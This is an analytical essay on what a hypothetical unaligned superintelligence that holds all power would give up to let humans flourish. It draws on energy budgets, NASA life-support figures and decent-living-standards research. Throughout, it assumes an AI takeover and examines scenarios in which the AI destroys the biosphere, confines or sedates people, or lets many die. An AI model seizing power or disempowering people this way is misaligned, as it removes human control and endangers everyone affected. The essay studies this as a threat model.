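# What it would cost a custodian AI to let humans flourish rather than merely survive

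## What would a custodian AI be paying for, and out of what budget?

A custodian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, that holds effectively all power and keeps humans alive although nobody succeeded in aligning it with them. Aligning an AI means building it so that it reliably wants what is good for the people it affects. The idea comes up in AI safety because debates about failed alignment are mostly about whether humans would die, and humans could survive in very different conditions. They could live in sealed rooms on a fixed ration, or in towns with schools and railways, surrounded by open country. Life in the towns would take more land, energy, matter, computing and time, and an AI that controlled all of these would have to give some of them up to provide it.

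### What the AI would be buying

Bare subsistence means only enough air, water, food, warmth and shelter to keep a person alive. Flourishing means a life with community, mobility, varied activity, health and the chance to raise a family. The marginal cost is the extra resources needed to move people from bare subsistence to flourishing. If each person needs s resources to subsist and f to flourish, the marginal cost for N people is N × (f − s). N does not stay fixed, because flourishing includes raising families, so an AI that provides for it well may face a rising cost.

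The AI would not have to supply everything that separates f from s. People provide most of their community for one another, so the AI would only have to let them live near enough to meet. But living space, transport and medical equipment require land, power and materials that the AI could use elsewhere.

The opportunity cost of leaving resources to humans is what the AI could otherwise have done with them. This can differ greatly from the physical quantity of resources. A wheat field absorbs a lot of sunlight, but an AI with no solar panels to put there loses nothing by leaving the wheat alone. The opportunity cost becomes high once the AI has panels ready and nowhere better to put them.

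All of this assumes that the AI has already chosen to spare people, which is disputed. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov thinks this outcome is likely because AIs might pick up a slight regard for human welfare from training on human writing. The discussion beneath the essay includes ways of preserving humanity that would take fewer resources, such as digitising everyone, or keeping genetic data and archives and restarting the species when convenient. Those options fall below bare subsistence because they keep nobody's body alive. The question here is what the AI would give living people beyond survival, once it has decided to keep them.

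### Resource budgets

How much the AI could provide for humans depends on its resource budget, which is the power and matter it controls at a given stage of its growth. Power is easier to compare across stages than matter, and is measured in watts, or joules of energy per second.

The smallest budget worth considering is the electricity that runs today's computers. Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 (International Energy Agency, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). That is an average of 55 gigawatts (own calculation: 485 TWh divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), and only part of it runs AI. An AI that had taken control would also control the rest of the world's energy system. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19,000 gigawatts (own calculation: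 6 × 10²⁰ joules divided by the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year). Ember, a think tank that contributes to the review, estimates that two-thirds of this supply is lost as waste heat.

Sunlight is the next step up. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky puts the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. He took the number from a language model, but geometry confirms it: a disc with Earth's radius of 6.4 million metres covers that fraction of a sphere 150 billion metres in radius. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, the value Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use in *Eternity in six hours*, so Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W (own calculation).

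To collect the rest, an AI would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting collectors that together capture much or all of a star's light. Each collector follows its own orbit, so the swarm does not need the strength of a solid shell. In Armstrong and Sandberg's sketch, lightweight mirrors made from Mercury's material concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The first collectors would power the mining for later ones, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that with this feedback, taking the planet apart would take only 31 years. Their estimate assumes full automation, which nobody has demonstrated at anything like this scale.

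The budget is far larger if the AI can use stars beyond the Sun. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) gives 4 × 10³⁷ W for the starlight of the Milky Way and 4 × 10⁴⁶ W for that of the "affectable universe", the region that a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach. This region is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes launched now could eventually reach, is smaller because probes travel slower than light. By Ord's method, probes that maintain half the speed of light could reach an eighth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg, who count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast, arrive at 116 million galaxies for probes launched at half the speed of light and 4.1 billion for probes launched at 99 per cent of it. Ord's 4 × 10⁴⁶ W is best read as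 an upper limit, and even at light speed it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies.

We can compare these budgets with the energy that human bodies burn. A person runs on roughly 100 W, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, so 8.2 billion people use about 0.82 terawatts (TW), or 8.2 × 10¹¹ W.

| Budget | Power (W) | Human metabolism, 0.82 TW, relative to it | Source of the budget |
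|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 15 times as large | IEA |
| All human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4 per cent | Energy Institute |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 parts in a million | Yudkowsky; Armstrong and Sandberg |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 parts in 10²⁶ | Ord |
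| Reachable universe (ceiling) | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 parts in 10³⁵ | Ord |

*Own calculation for the third column: 8.2 billion people × 100 W, divided by each budget.*

The same energy demand can exceed an AI's entire supply or be a negligible part of it, depending on the stage. Powering every human body would take fifteen times the electricity that data centres use today. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of about 108 GW, and human metabolism would still be more than seven times that. A complete Dyson swarm would capture the output of the Sun, which emits enough energy to cover a year of human metabolism in about 70 billionths of a second (own calculation: 0.82 TW × one year, divided by 3.8 × 10²⁶ W).

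The top row overstates the burden in one respect. Crops run on sunlight, and an AI confined to data centres has no other use for most of the sunlight that falls on farmland, so it could let people farm and give up almost nothing. The burden would become overwhelming only if the AI wanted the land for itself and moved people into enclosures that it had to power. The difficult stage is therefore a middle one, when the AI can already use much of the Earth's surface but does not yet have much industry elsewhere.

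The 100 W for metabolism is also a minimum, because it covers only the energy in the food a body burns. Growing that food, cleaning the air and heating the rooms all take more. The far end of the table counts only starlight, and Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. A mature AI might therefore command much more power than the table shows, which would lower the share needed to support humans.

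How many extra resources an AI would need to let humans flourish depends on what it needs to keep them alive. Earth receives about 210,000 times the power that its people's bodies use (own calculation: 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W divided by 8.2 × 10¹¹ W). If an AI can keep everyone alive in sealed habitats on something near the smaller figure, then an open, sunlit planet is an extra, and nearly all the resources it takes up go to flourishing. If keeping people alive requires a living Earth anyway, the AI has already given up those resources by sparing them, and flourishing adds comparatively little. Much of the disagreement over whether good lives require few extra resources is about which baseline is right.

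### Share, amount and lost time

The share of the AI's resources spent this way is the marginal cost divided by the resource budget. If people keep receiving the same things, the share shrinks as the AI grows. Between today's data centres and a finished Dyson swarm, the budget grows by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵, and the share falls by the same factor.

Human bodies use enough power to run today's data centres fifteen times over, and that amount stays the same however much of the Sun's output the AI captures. How much the AI would miss this power depends on what it wants. The last terawatt may be worth very little to it if its projects run into diminishing returns. But if every additional joule serves its aims as well as the one before, abundance would not make the AI more generous.

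Delay has to be counted separately from power, because an arrangement that uses few watts can still slow the AI down. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that sparing the Earth would do this. The AI starts here, with oceans it could use as coolant and rock it could turn into probes, and leaving them alone would hold it up while galaxies drift out of reach. Ord estimates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or some three galaxies. In starlight, a year's delay forfeits about 8 × 10³⁶ W, roughly 10²⁵ times the power of all human bodies (own calculation: 4 × 10⁴⁶ W divided by 5 billion, then by 8.2 × 10¹¹ W). An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could therefore lose far more by waiting a year for people than by feeding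 them.

Ord finds the same rate less alarming. A delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and he thinks waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. Here too, the loss is enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total, and which measure matters depends on the AI's preferences.

Writers who disagree about the fate of humans under such an AI agree on much of this arithmetic. Nesov argues that AIs that choose to keep humanity would also give people good lives, because the machinery for a good human world would take only a fraction of whatever resources the AIs allot to people. If Anyone Builds It replies that an AI has no reason to provide something just because it takes few resources, and Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of a billionaire's $170 billion, which the billionaire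 still doesn't give to whoever asks. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nesov assumes an AI that cares at least slightly about people, while Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the sheer size of the Solar System would protect them from one that doesn't. Neither argument settles whether an AI that cares just enough to keep people alive would also spend the extra resources they need to flourish.

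## What does it take to keep people alive and nothing more?

An AI that wanted to keep people physically alive with as few resources as possible might put them in sealed shelters. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people survived in a shelter. The essay says that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people physically alive, which would take more than running them as software. The designers of spacecraft, which are also sealed shelters, have worked out what a body needs.

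### What a body takes in and gives off

*Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (Anderson, Ewert and Keener, 2018) lists the figures that NASA's life-support engineers plan from. Its standard astronaut weighs 82 kg and each day breathes in 0.82 kg of oxygen, takes in 2.5 kg of water, and eats 1.5 kg of food containing 12.6 megajoules (MJ) of energy. The body releases about 1 kg of carbon dioxide and 12 MJ of heat a day, which averages 139 W (own calculation: 12 MJ divided by 86,400 seconds). This is more than the 100 W used earlier because astronauts are large and exercise a lot. A population that included children and old people would eat about a third less per person.

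The room's temperature and air need constant attention. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets an operating temperature range of 18 to 27 °C, and a later revision of the same brief, NASA (2023), limits the hourly average of carbon dioxide to 3 millimetres of mercury, or 0.4 per cent of normal air pressure. A person sealed in 18 cubic metres would reach that limit in about three hours (own calculation: the limit equals 0.13 kg of carbon dioxide in that volume, and a person exhales 1.04 kg a day).

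Anderson and colleagues give 18.4 cubic metres as the optimal free space per person on a trip to Mars, 9.9 as enough for normal performance and 5.1 as tolerable. At the optimal figure, everyone now alive would fit into a cube 5.3 km on a side, not counting machinery (own calculation: 8.2 billion × 18.4 m³). Living space therefore requires few resources at this standard.

### How much air and water a shelter can reuse

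On the International Space Station, NASA recycles nearly all the water, as Kekatos (2023) reports in *NASA says 98% of astronauts' urine, sweat can be recycled*. Oxygen is harder to recycle. The station splits water to give the crew oxygen, and can then use a Sabatier reactor to combine the leftover hydrogen with exhaled carbon dioxide (NASA, 2015). The reaction produces water, which the station reuses, and methane, in which half of the hydrogen is lost.

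The conversion rates in *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) imply that this loop recovers about half of the oxygen. Making a day's supply of oxygen (0.89 kg) leaves enough hydrogen to react with 0.61 kg of carbon dioxide, which produces 0.50 kg of water, and that water yields 0.44 kg of oxygen (own calculation). The loss matters on the way to Mars, but an AI on Earth could make up for it with seawater.

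Keeping the machines working for decades is a bigger problem. NASA's 2026 status report, *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control*, still describes life support beyond low Earth orbit as particularly challenging. For missions lasting several decades, Anderson and colleagues assume that crews would grow at least half their food and make some of their hardware on site. A permanent shelter therefore needs some industry to support it, which a custodian AI would already have.

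The station's life-support equipment draws 5.3 kW and its cooling system 8.7 kW, or about 0.9 and 1.5 kW per person for a crew of six (own calculation). The cooling system also serves computers and experiments, so cooling for the people alone must take less power, and a shelter for thousands could use larger, more efficient machines. For a big, well-designed shelter, 0.1 kW per person seems a reasonable guess, with the station's 0.9 kW as the upper end.

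### Food from fields, lamps and tanks

Food takes far more energy than air or water, and the amount depends on how the AI produces it.

Suppose first that people live on wheat grown outdoors. One astronaut's ration for a year takes about 330 kg of grain. Growing that much requires 940 square metres of land at 3.5 tonnes per hectare, which is close to the world average, or 410 square metres at 8 tonnes per hectare (own calculation, with 14 MJ of food energy per kilogram). Fuel and fertiliser need about 30 W per person, if each kilogram of grain takes 3 MJ to produce. Sunlight supplies the rest of the energy. The field receives 80 to 190 kW of it on average to deliver 146 W of food energy (own calculation, at 200 W per square metre).

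To grow food indoors, the AI would have to power lamps. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a plant-growth chamber uses 2.6 kW per square metre, most of it for lamps. A varied diet from all of their candidate crops takes 65 square metres per person, which would require 170 kW (own calculation). However, this estimate assumes old sodium lamps, and soybeans take up 71 per cent of the area. An AI interested only in keeping people alive would choose a more productive crop and better lamps.

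Potatoes are a good candidate. In NASA's tests they yielded 21 grams of dry food per square metre per day, and Anderson and colleagues list the light they received as 28 moles of photons per square metre per day. (Growers count photons because photosynthesis depends more on their number than on their energy.) A person eating only potatoes would need 37 square metres of plants and about 1,050 moles of photons a day. The LEDs that Anderson and colleagues describe produce 1.66 micromoles of photons per joule, so the lamps alone would use 7.3 kW. At 3 micromoles per joule, roughly what good LEDs now achieve, they would use 4 kW. Even red lamps that turned all their electricity into light would use 2.2 kW (own calculations, assuming 16 MJ per kilogram of dry potato).

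Measured results are no better. Anderson and colleagues report that real chambers produce 1.6 to 10 grams of plant matter per kilowatt-hour, and the higher figure comes from a greenhouse at the South Pole. On the generous assumption that every gram is dry and edible, growing a daily ration would take 3.3 to 20 kW (own calculation). The plants do save energy elsewhere by producing oxygen. Potatoes covering 37 square metres release 1.2 kg a day, more than the 0.82 kg a person breathes.

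Microbes can provide food without photosynthesis. Electricity splits water, bacteria feed on the hydrogen and take carbon from carbon dioxide, and the operator harvests and dries them. The process needs no farmland and runs in a closed system (*Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production*, 2022). Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, modelled the whole chain from solar panel to food and found that it yields more than ten times the protein of any staple crop per unit of land, and at least twice the calories. The review *Microbial Proteins* (2025) gives a land saving of 10 to 100 times, but it compares microbes with livestock, which use far more land than crops.

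Assuming that 10 to 25 per cent of the electricity ends up as food energy, a ration takes 0.6 to 1.5 kW (own calculation). Electrolysis keeps about 70 per cent of the energy, and bacteria might store a third of what remains, before losses in capturing carbon dioxide, stirring and drying. Today's solar farms average about 10 W per square metre of ground, so one person's food would need 60 to 150 square metres of solar farm. Lamp-grown potatoes would need 400 square metres or more, about as much land as it takes to feed one person from a good wheat field.

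Nobody could live on the bacteria alone. They contain up to 75 per cent protein, according to the review *Microbes* (2021), and people fall ill on a diet that is mostly protein. The AI would also have to make sugars and fats, using other microbes or chemistry. This is physically possible, but no factory yet feeds people entirely this way.

### Shelter against open country

Yudkowsky's allowance of 800 GW for keeping everyone's body running covers only metabolism. A shelter that also provides microbial food and life support uses roughly 0.7 to 2.4 kW per person, or 6 to 20 terawatts (TW) for 8.2 billion people. Growing the food under lamps instead raises the total to at least 34 TW, well above the 19 TW that humanity uses today for everything.

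So a shelter is not necessarily the option that uses the least power. Decent living energy, the energy one person needs for a defined set of decent material conditions, is around 500 W in the lower published estimates. The lamps needed to grow a potato diet for one person use eight times as much. Even a shelter with microbial food probably uses more power per person than a decent life on a living Earth, where sunlight grows the crops and plants renew the air.

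A shelter on a ruined planet would also have to pump its heat outside. If the surroundings were at 100 °C and the rooms at 27 °C, an ideal heat pump would need 0.24 joules of work for every joule it removed (own calculation, 73 kelvin divided by 300). A shelter that grew its food under lamps would then need at least another kilowatt per person, and more in practice, because real pumps perform much worse than ideal ones.

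Once the AI can use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the shelter becomes the option that leaves it more energy. That sunlight comes to about 21 megawatts per person (own calculation: 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W divided by 8.2 billion), while a shelter needs only a few kilowatts, so at that stage the ranking in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is right.

### Would people survive confinement?

All these figures are based on the assumption that people with air, water, food and a warm room stay alive. Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars and back, tested something close to this. Six healthy men lived for 520 days in a 550-cubic-metre chamber in Moscow, with an average of 92 cubic metres each, five times NASA's optimal figure.

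In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) recorded six men's movements with wrist monitors and tested their mood, stress and alertness every week. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks. Two men, possibly including him, rated themselves the most stressed and exhausted and accounted for 85 per cent of reported conflicts. One of these two developed lasting insomnia. Two of the six showed no disturbance or distress.

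Antarctic stations provide a larger sample. Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues interviewed 313 men and women after a winter at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole (*Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica*, 2004). About 5 per cent had developed a disorder that met standard psychiatric criteria, most often a mood disorder.

Most people came through both settings reasonably well, so the results do not show that confinement is fatal. But they were screened volunteers who had work, companions and a date for going home. A shelter for everyone would hold children, people who were already ill and people who had just lost the world outside, none with a release date. Rates of serious distress would very likely be higher, and an AI committed to keeping each person alive would have to prevent suicide and violence.

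The custodian could do this with sedatives, and sedated people would still meet the definition of bare subsistence. Otherwise it would need to provide some company and activity, which space planners already treat as part of keeping a crew working. The schedule that Anderson and colleagues use gives astronauts 2.5 hours a day for exercise, hygiene and setting up, partly because weightlessness weakens the body. It also gives them six hours of recreation on each weekend day. Missions of about 20 weeks or longer include private sleeping areas.

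Exercise and company take little power. NASA's figures for food and heat already include exercise, and people can keep one another company if the AI lets them meet. A workable minimum therefore includes part of what makes a life good, which narrows the gap between subsistence and flourishing. The minimum must also allow some births, because without them the shelter would be empty in about a century unless the AI could stop ageing.

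### How many people the AI keeps

The total rises in proportion to the number of people. Keeping 10,000 people alive takes about a millionth of what 8.2 billion would need (own calculation: 10,000 divided by 8.2 billion is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶). Even with lamp-grown food at 4 kW per person, 10,000 people would use about 40 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the power that data centres draw today. Small groups are somewhat less efficient, since a shelter needs repair shops however few people live there, but this hardly matters when the total is about a million times smaller.

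An AI trying to save resources would gain much more by keeping fewer people than by keeping them in worse conditions. At 1 kW each, everyone now alive would use 8.2 TW, enough to give 10,000 people 820 MW each. An AI that wanted only the species to survive could therefore provide almost any standard of living from a very early stage, which it could not do if it wanted to keep every living person alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of all people would die in a takeover. That would only halve the total power use, a smaller saving than producing food with microbes instead of growing it under lamps.

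| Way of keeping people alive | Power per person | Land per person | 8.2 billion people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit farms on a living Earth | 0.1–0.2 kW | 410–940 m² of farmland | 0.8–1.6 TW | 1–2 MW |
| Shelter with microbial food | 0.7–2.4 kW | 70–240 m² of solar farm | 6–20 TW | 7–24 MW |
| Shelter with lamp-grown food | 4–21 kW | 400–2,100 m² of solar farm | 34–170 TW | 40–210 MW |

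*Own calculations from the figures above. The first row excludes sunlight and adds a rough allowance for cooking, pumping water and modest heating. The shelter rows include 0.1 to 0.9 kW for air, water and cooling, and assume surroundings at ordinary temperatures.*

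## How much more does a good human life require?

A human body can survive on 100 to 200 W if sunlight grows its food. Estimating how much more a good life takes requires deciding what a good life contains. Researchers who study energy and poverty have done this to learn whether the world could end poverty without wrecking the climate. Their figures assume human technology and institutions, and a superintelligent AI could probably improve on both.

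### From needs to a list of goods

Most of this research starts from *Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017), which lists material goods that people everywhere need, whatever else they want from life. Rao and Min took philosophers' accounts of basic needs and capabilities and worked out which goods those needs depend on. A good belongs on the list if it doesn't stop anyone else from meeting their needs and is either the only way to meet some need or the way that an overwhelming majority of people prefer in every country where they can get and afford it. Alcohol fails because it damages health, however popular it is. Refrigerators pass because nearly every household that can afford one has one. Meat is unnecessary if other diets provide the same nutrients, so Rao and Min specify the nutrients and leave the diet to local choice.

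The list includes food and cold storage, a solid house with electric light and heating or cooling, 50 litres of water a day, a toilet, clothes and access to a washing machine. Homes need at least 30 square metres for up to three people, and 10 more for each additional person. The social part includes nine years of school, a phone, a television or computer, transport, and public space for gathering. For health care, Rao and Min looked for the point where extra spending stops lengthening lives. They found that spending matters most as a country's life expectancy rises from about 70 to 75 years, and they suggest $450 to $700 per person per year.

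Rao and Min leave out whatever material goods cannot provide. In their view, self-esteem depends far less on possessions than on how people treat each other. They also take political rights for granted without estimating what they would require, and this omission matters more under a custodian AI than in a study of poverty. One of the capabilities they draw on is control over one's environment. People living under an AI that holds all power would lack much of that control, and better houses or more energy would not make up for it.

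### Energy for a decent life

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020) estimated the energy needed to provide everything on the list. They multiplied the amount of each good a person uses by the energy needed per unit, then added up the results. For heating and cooling, they allow 15 square metres of floor per person in a household of four. A very efficient building needs 20 to 60 MJ per square metre per year, which comes to 10 to 29 W per person (own calculation). Four kilograms of new clothes a year, at 100 MJ per kilogram, add another 13 W, and running a phone adds less than 1 W.

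The total is 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, or 485 W. It ranges from 13 GJ to 18.4 GJ between countries, mainly because people in some places travel further or need more heating. These figures are for final energy, which is the energy that reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket. Primary energy also includes what power stations and refineries lose. The total leaves out the energy in the food itself, which comes from sunlight on the fields.

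At this level people would have homes kept at around 20 °C all year, hot water, a laptop per household, hospitals, schools up to age 19 and 5,000 to 15,000 km of travel a year. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that everyone uses the most efficient technology and that no one consumes much more than they need.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, kept today's technology instead and arrived at a similar figure, about 17 GJ or 540 W. Their regional averages vary more, from 9 GJ in South Asia to 36 GJ in North America. The two studies can be broken down by need:

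| Need | Kikstra and colleagues (W per person) | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (W per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 225 | 95 |
| Health care, water and hygiene | 95 | 95 |
| Food production, cooking and cold storage | 70 | 95 |
| Housing | 65 (with clothing) | 50 |
| Education and communication | 15 | 60 (with clothing) |
| New and replacement construction | 70 | counted under each need |
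| Power supply, shops and freight | not listed separately | 95 |
| **Total** | **540** | **485** |

*Own calculations from the rounded figures in both studies. Kikstra and colleagues' yearly totals are divided by their 9.2 billion people. The right-hand column adds up to slightly more than its total because of rounding.*

Social life takes little energy. Kikstra and colleagues estimate that schools, phones and televisions together use about 15 W per person, roughly as much as one LED bulb, although the estimate leaves out data centres and the rest of the internet's equipment. The energy that friends and relatives need is already counted in their own shares.

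The two studies differ most on travel. Kikstra and colleagues assume 23.4 km a day, or about 8,500 km a year. That is well within Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' range, but Kikstra and colleagues assume today's cars and buses, which use much more energy per kilometre than the advanced vehicles in the earlier study. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* and also found that estimates vary most for transport needs. An AI that could build better vehicles would probably reduce the energy needed for travel more than for anything else. It could also house people closer to where they want to go, but that would restrict where they could live.

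Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also tested less frugal lives. Smaller households with more space, more meat, more flights and more private cars raise the total to about 24 GJ. Less advanced technology raises it to 26 GJ, and the two together raise it to 40 GJ, or 1.3 kW. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, use an updated range, from 14.7 GJ with the best technology to 21.5 GJ with ordinary good practice. For 8.5 billion people, this is 30 to 44 per cent of current world energy use. Hickel and Sullivan follow Millward-Hopkins in adding 40 per cent for the degree of inequality that the public considers fair.

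The world has enough energy for everyone to live decently, but Hickel and Sullivan estimate that more than 80 per cent of people lack at least one item on the list. A custodian AI that wanted people to flourish would therefore have to improve most people's conditions rather than leave them alone. According to Kikstra and colleagues, building the missing houses, railways and water systems by 2040 would take about 290 exajoules, less than three-quarters of the energy the world uses in a year. Sunlight brings that much energy to Earth in 28 minutes (own calculation: 2.9 × 10²⁰ joules divided by 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W).

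### Materials

People also need buildings, vehicles and pipes, and these wear out. Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk (2023) traced the goods on the list back to their raw materials. Hickel and Sullivan use that data to derive a requirement of 3.27 tonnes of materials per person per year, assuming renewable energy, vegetarian diets, efficient appliances, apartment buildings and more public transport. The figure would be 4.74 tonnes with fewer of these changes, and could fall to 1.9 with vegan diets and more potatoes. In *Raw material requirements for reducing global poverty calculated by weight* (2023), the University of Freiburg's announcement of the work, Pauliuk warns that the study gives only a rough idea of magnitude.

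A later study of 176 countries, *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* by Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, explains some of the spread. It found that a decent life with 2015 technology requires 3 tonnes of raw material a year in Ethiopia and 16 in South Africa, where three-quarters of the total comes from generating electricity, mostly by burning coal. With low-carbon electricity, half as much meat and more cycling, every country would need between 2 and 5 tonnes. An AI that ran on sunlight would have no reason to mine coal for people, so the range of 2 to 5 tonnes is the better guide.

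The stock of things in use is larger than the yearly flow, at 26 to 29 tonnes per person. For 8.2 billion people this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ kg, a little over a billionth of the half of Mercury that Armstrong and Sandberg would turn into mirrors (own calculation). Most of this stock already exists. The world would have to add 12 per cent to what it has today, according to *New study estimates that moderate additions to societies material stocks could achieve*, a REMASS web page on the project's study by Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues, *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*. At current construction rates the world could finish by 2030 if it gave this work priority. Supplying matter is therefore unlikely to be the AI's main burden at any stage, because an AI able to take planets apart could easily spare this much, and one at an earlier stage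 could leave people the buildings they have.

### Where more energy stops helping

A list of minimum goods cannot show whether people would do better with more. *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson, Ahlström and colleagues, 2022) instead compares how whole countries fare at different levels of energy use. Stanford News (2022) reports that the study used nine measures of well-being and data from 140 countries between 1971 and 2018. The researchers looked at the best results countries achieved with a given amount of energy, rather than fitting a line through the average country.

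Eight of the nine measures improve steeply with energy use and then level off somewhere between 10 and 75 GJ of primary energy per person a year, according to the news site EnterpriseAM. These include life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and sanitation. The top of this range, 75 GJ or 2.4 kW, is slightly below the current world average of about 79 GJ. Americans used 284 GJ, or 9 kW, nearly four times as much, according to Cool Coalition (2022), a network on efficient cooling. In principle, the energy humanity uses today would bring everyone close to the best results on record if people shared it evenly.

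Because Jackson and colleagues looked at the best performers, the plateau shows what a society can achieve with 75 GJ, and many countries achieve less. That suits this question fairly well, since a capable AI that wanted people to do well should at least match the best-run countries. A more serious difficulty is that some of the measures have a maximum. No country can give more than 100 per cent of its people access to sanitation, and happiness surveys stop at ten. Scores could therefore level off while life kept improving in ways nobody measured. The data are also national averages and do not show what would happen to a rich country that cut its energy use quickly.

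Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the saturation point higher, with social outcomes no longer improving only above 100 to 150 GJ of primary energy, or 3.2 to 4.8 kW. But an AI that supplied solar electricity would avoid most of the losses in burning fuel. The world turns about 600 exajoules of primary energy into 418 of final energy, so 75 GJ of primary energy is roughly 52 GJ of final energy, or 1.7 kW (own calculation). A cautious reading is that 2.4 kW gives people most of the benefit of extra energy, and that 5 kW very probably does.

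### Lives that go well on very little

Some people say they are satisfied with their lives on far less than this. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people from Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world for *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024). Only 64 per cent of the households had any cash income. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, which is typical of wealthy Scandinavian countries, but the lowest site average was 5.1.

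The Global Flourishing Study is much larger and covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security as well as satisfaction. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues published its first results in 2025, from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. Indonesia scored highest overall and Japan lowest, although Japan is far richer and uses several times as much energy per person. Richer countries tended to score higher on financial security and on how people rate their lives, but lower on meaning.

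Answers like these are hard to compare across cultures. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and people everywhere adjust their expectations to what they have. Someone who has lost two children to preventable disease may still give her life an eight. Flourishing as defined here includes health, and small-scale societies often lack the hospitals, vaccines and clean water on the decent living list. These surveys are weak evidence that an AI could skip such things, but better evidence that once people have them, much of what they value, especially relationships and a sense of purpose, doesn't require more energy. Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?* also lists connection to nature among the sources of well-being that have no obvious link to consumption once basic needs are met.

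Nature does need land, however, and so do many of the lives that Galbraith and colleagues recorded, because people in these communities often depend on forests, pastures and fisheries. Foraging is the extreme case. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues put the energy use of late Stone Age foragers at only about 5 GJ a year, but cite an estimate that foraging could support less than 1 per cent of today's population. Each forager would therefore need at least 1.6 square kilometres of land (own calculation: 135 million square kilometres outside Antarctica, divided by 82 million people). An AI that wanted the Earth's surface for itself could have to give up far more of it for a forager than for someone living in an apartment with a laptop.

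### Land and crowding

Farming takes up more land than any other human activity. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts farmland at about 48 million square kilometres, a little over a third of all land outside Antarctica. Roughly two-thirds of farmland is pasture. The total is 5,900 square metres per person (own calculation). Even at an astronaut's ration, feeding everyone only wheat would take just 3.4 to 7.7 million square kilometres (own calculation from the 410 to 940 square metres per person given earlier). Livestock accounts for most of the difference.

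People can eat well on less land than they farm now. Vélez-Henao and colleagues find that decent living for everyone would occupy about 22 million square kilometres with 2015 technology and diets, less than half of today's farmland. Meat alone would take 4 million of those 22 million. In their efficient scenario, the land needed per person ranges from 1,424 to 6,615 square metres, depending on the country.

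Food from microbes would free nearly all of this land. Feeding everyone this way would require 0.5 to 1.2 million square kilometres of solar farms and free around 47 million (own calculation from the 60 to 150 square metres per person given earlier). It would take 0.6 to 1.5 kW of electricity per person, more than everything else in a decent life combined. People might also want to keep some fields, since many enjoy farming and gardening.

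Crowding people indoors fairly clearly harms them, which limits how tightly the AI could house them without making them miserable. Rao and Min mention disease, stress, and the loss of privacy and personal freedom. They base their minimum partly on Taiwan, which recommends 7 to 13 square metres per person, and South Korea, which sets 12 for one person and 8 to 10 for each additional person. Both are densely populated and well off, so people there can presumably live decently at these standards, though most would like more.

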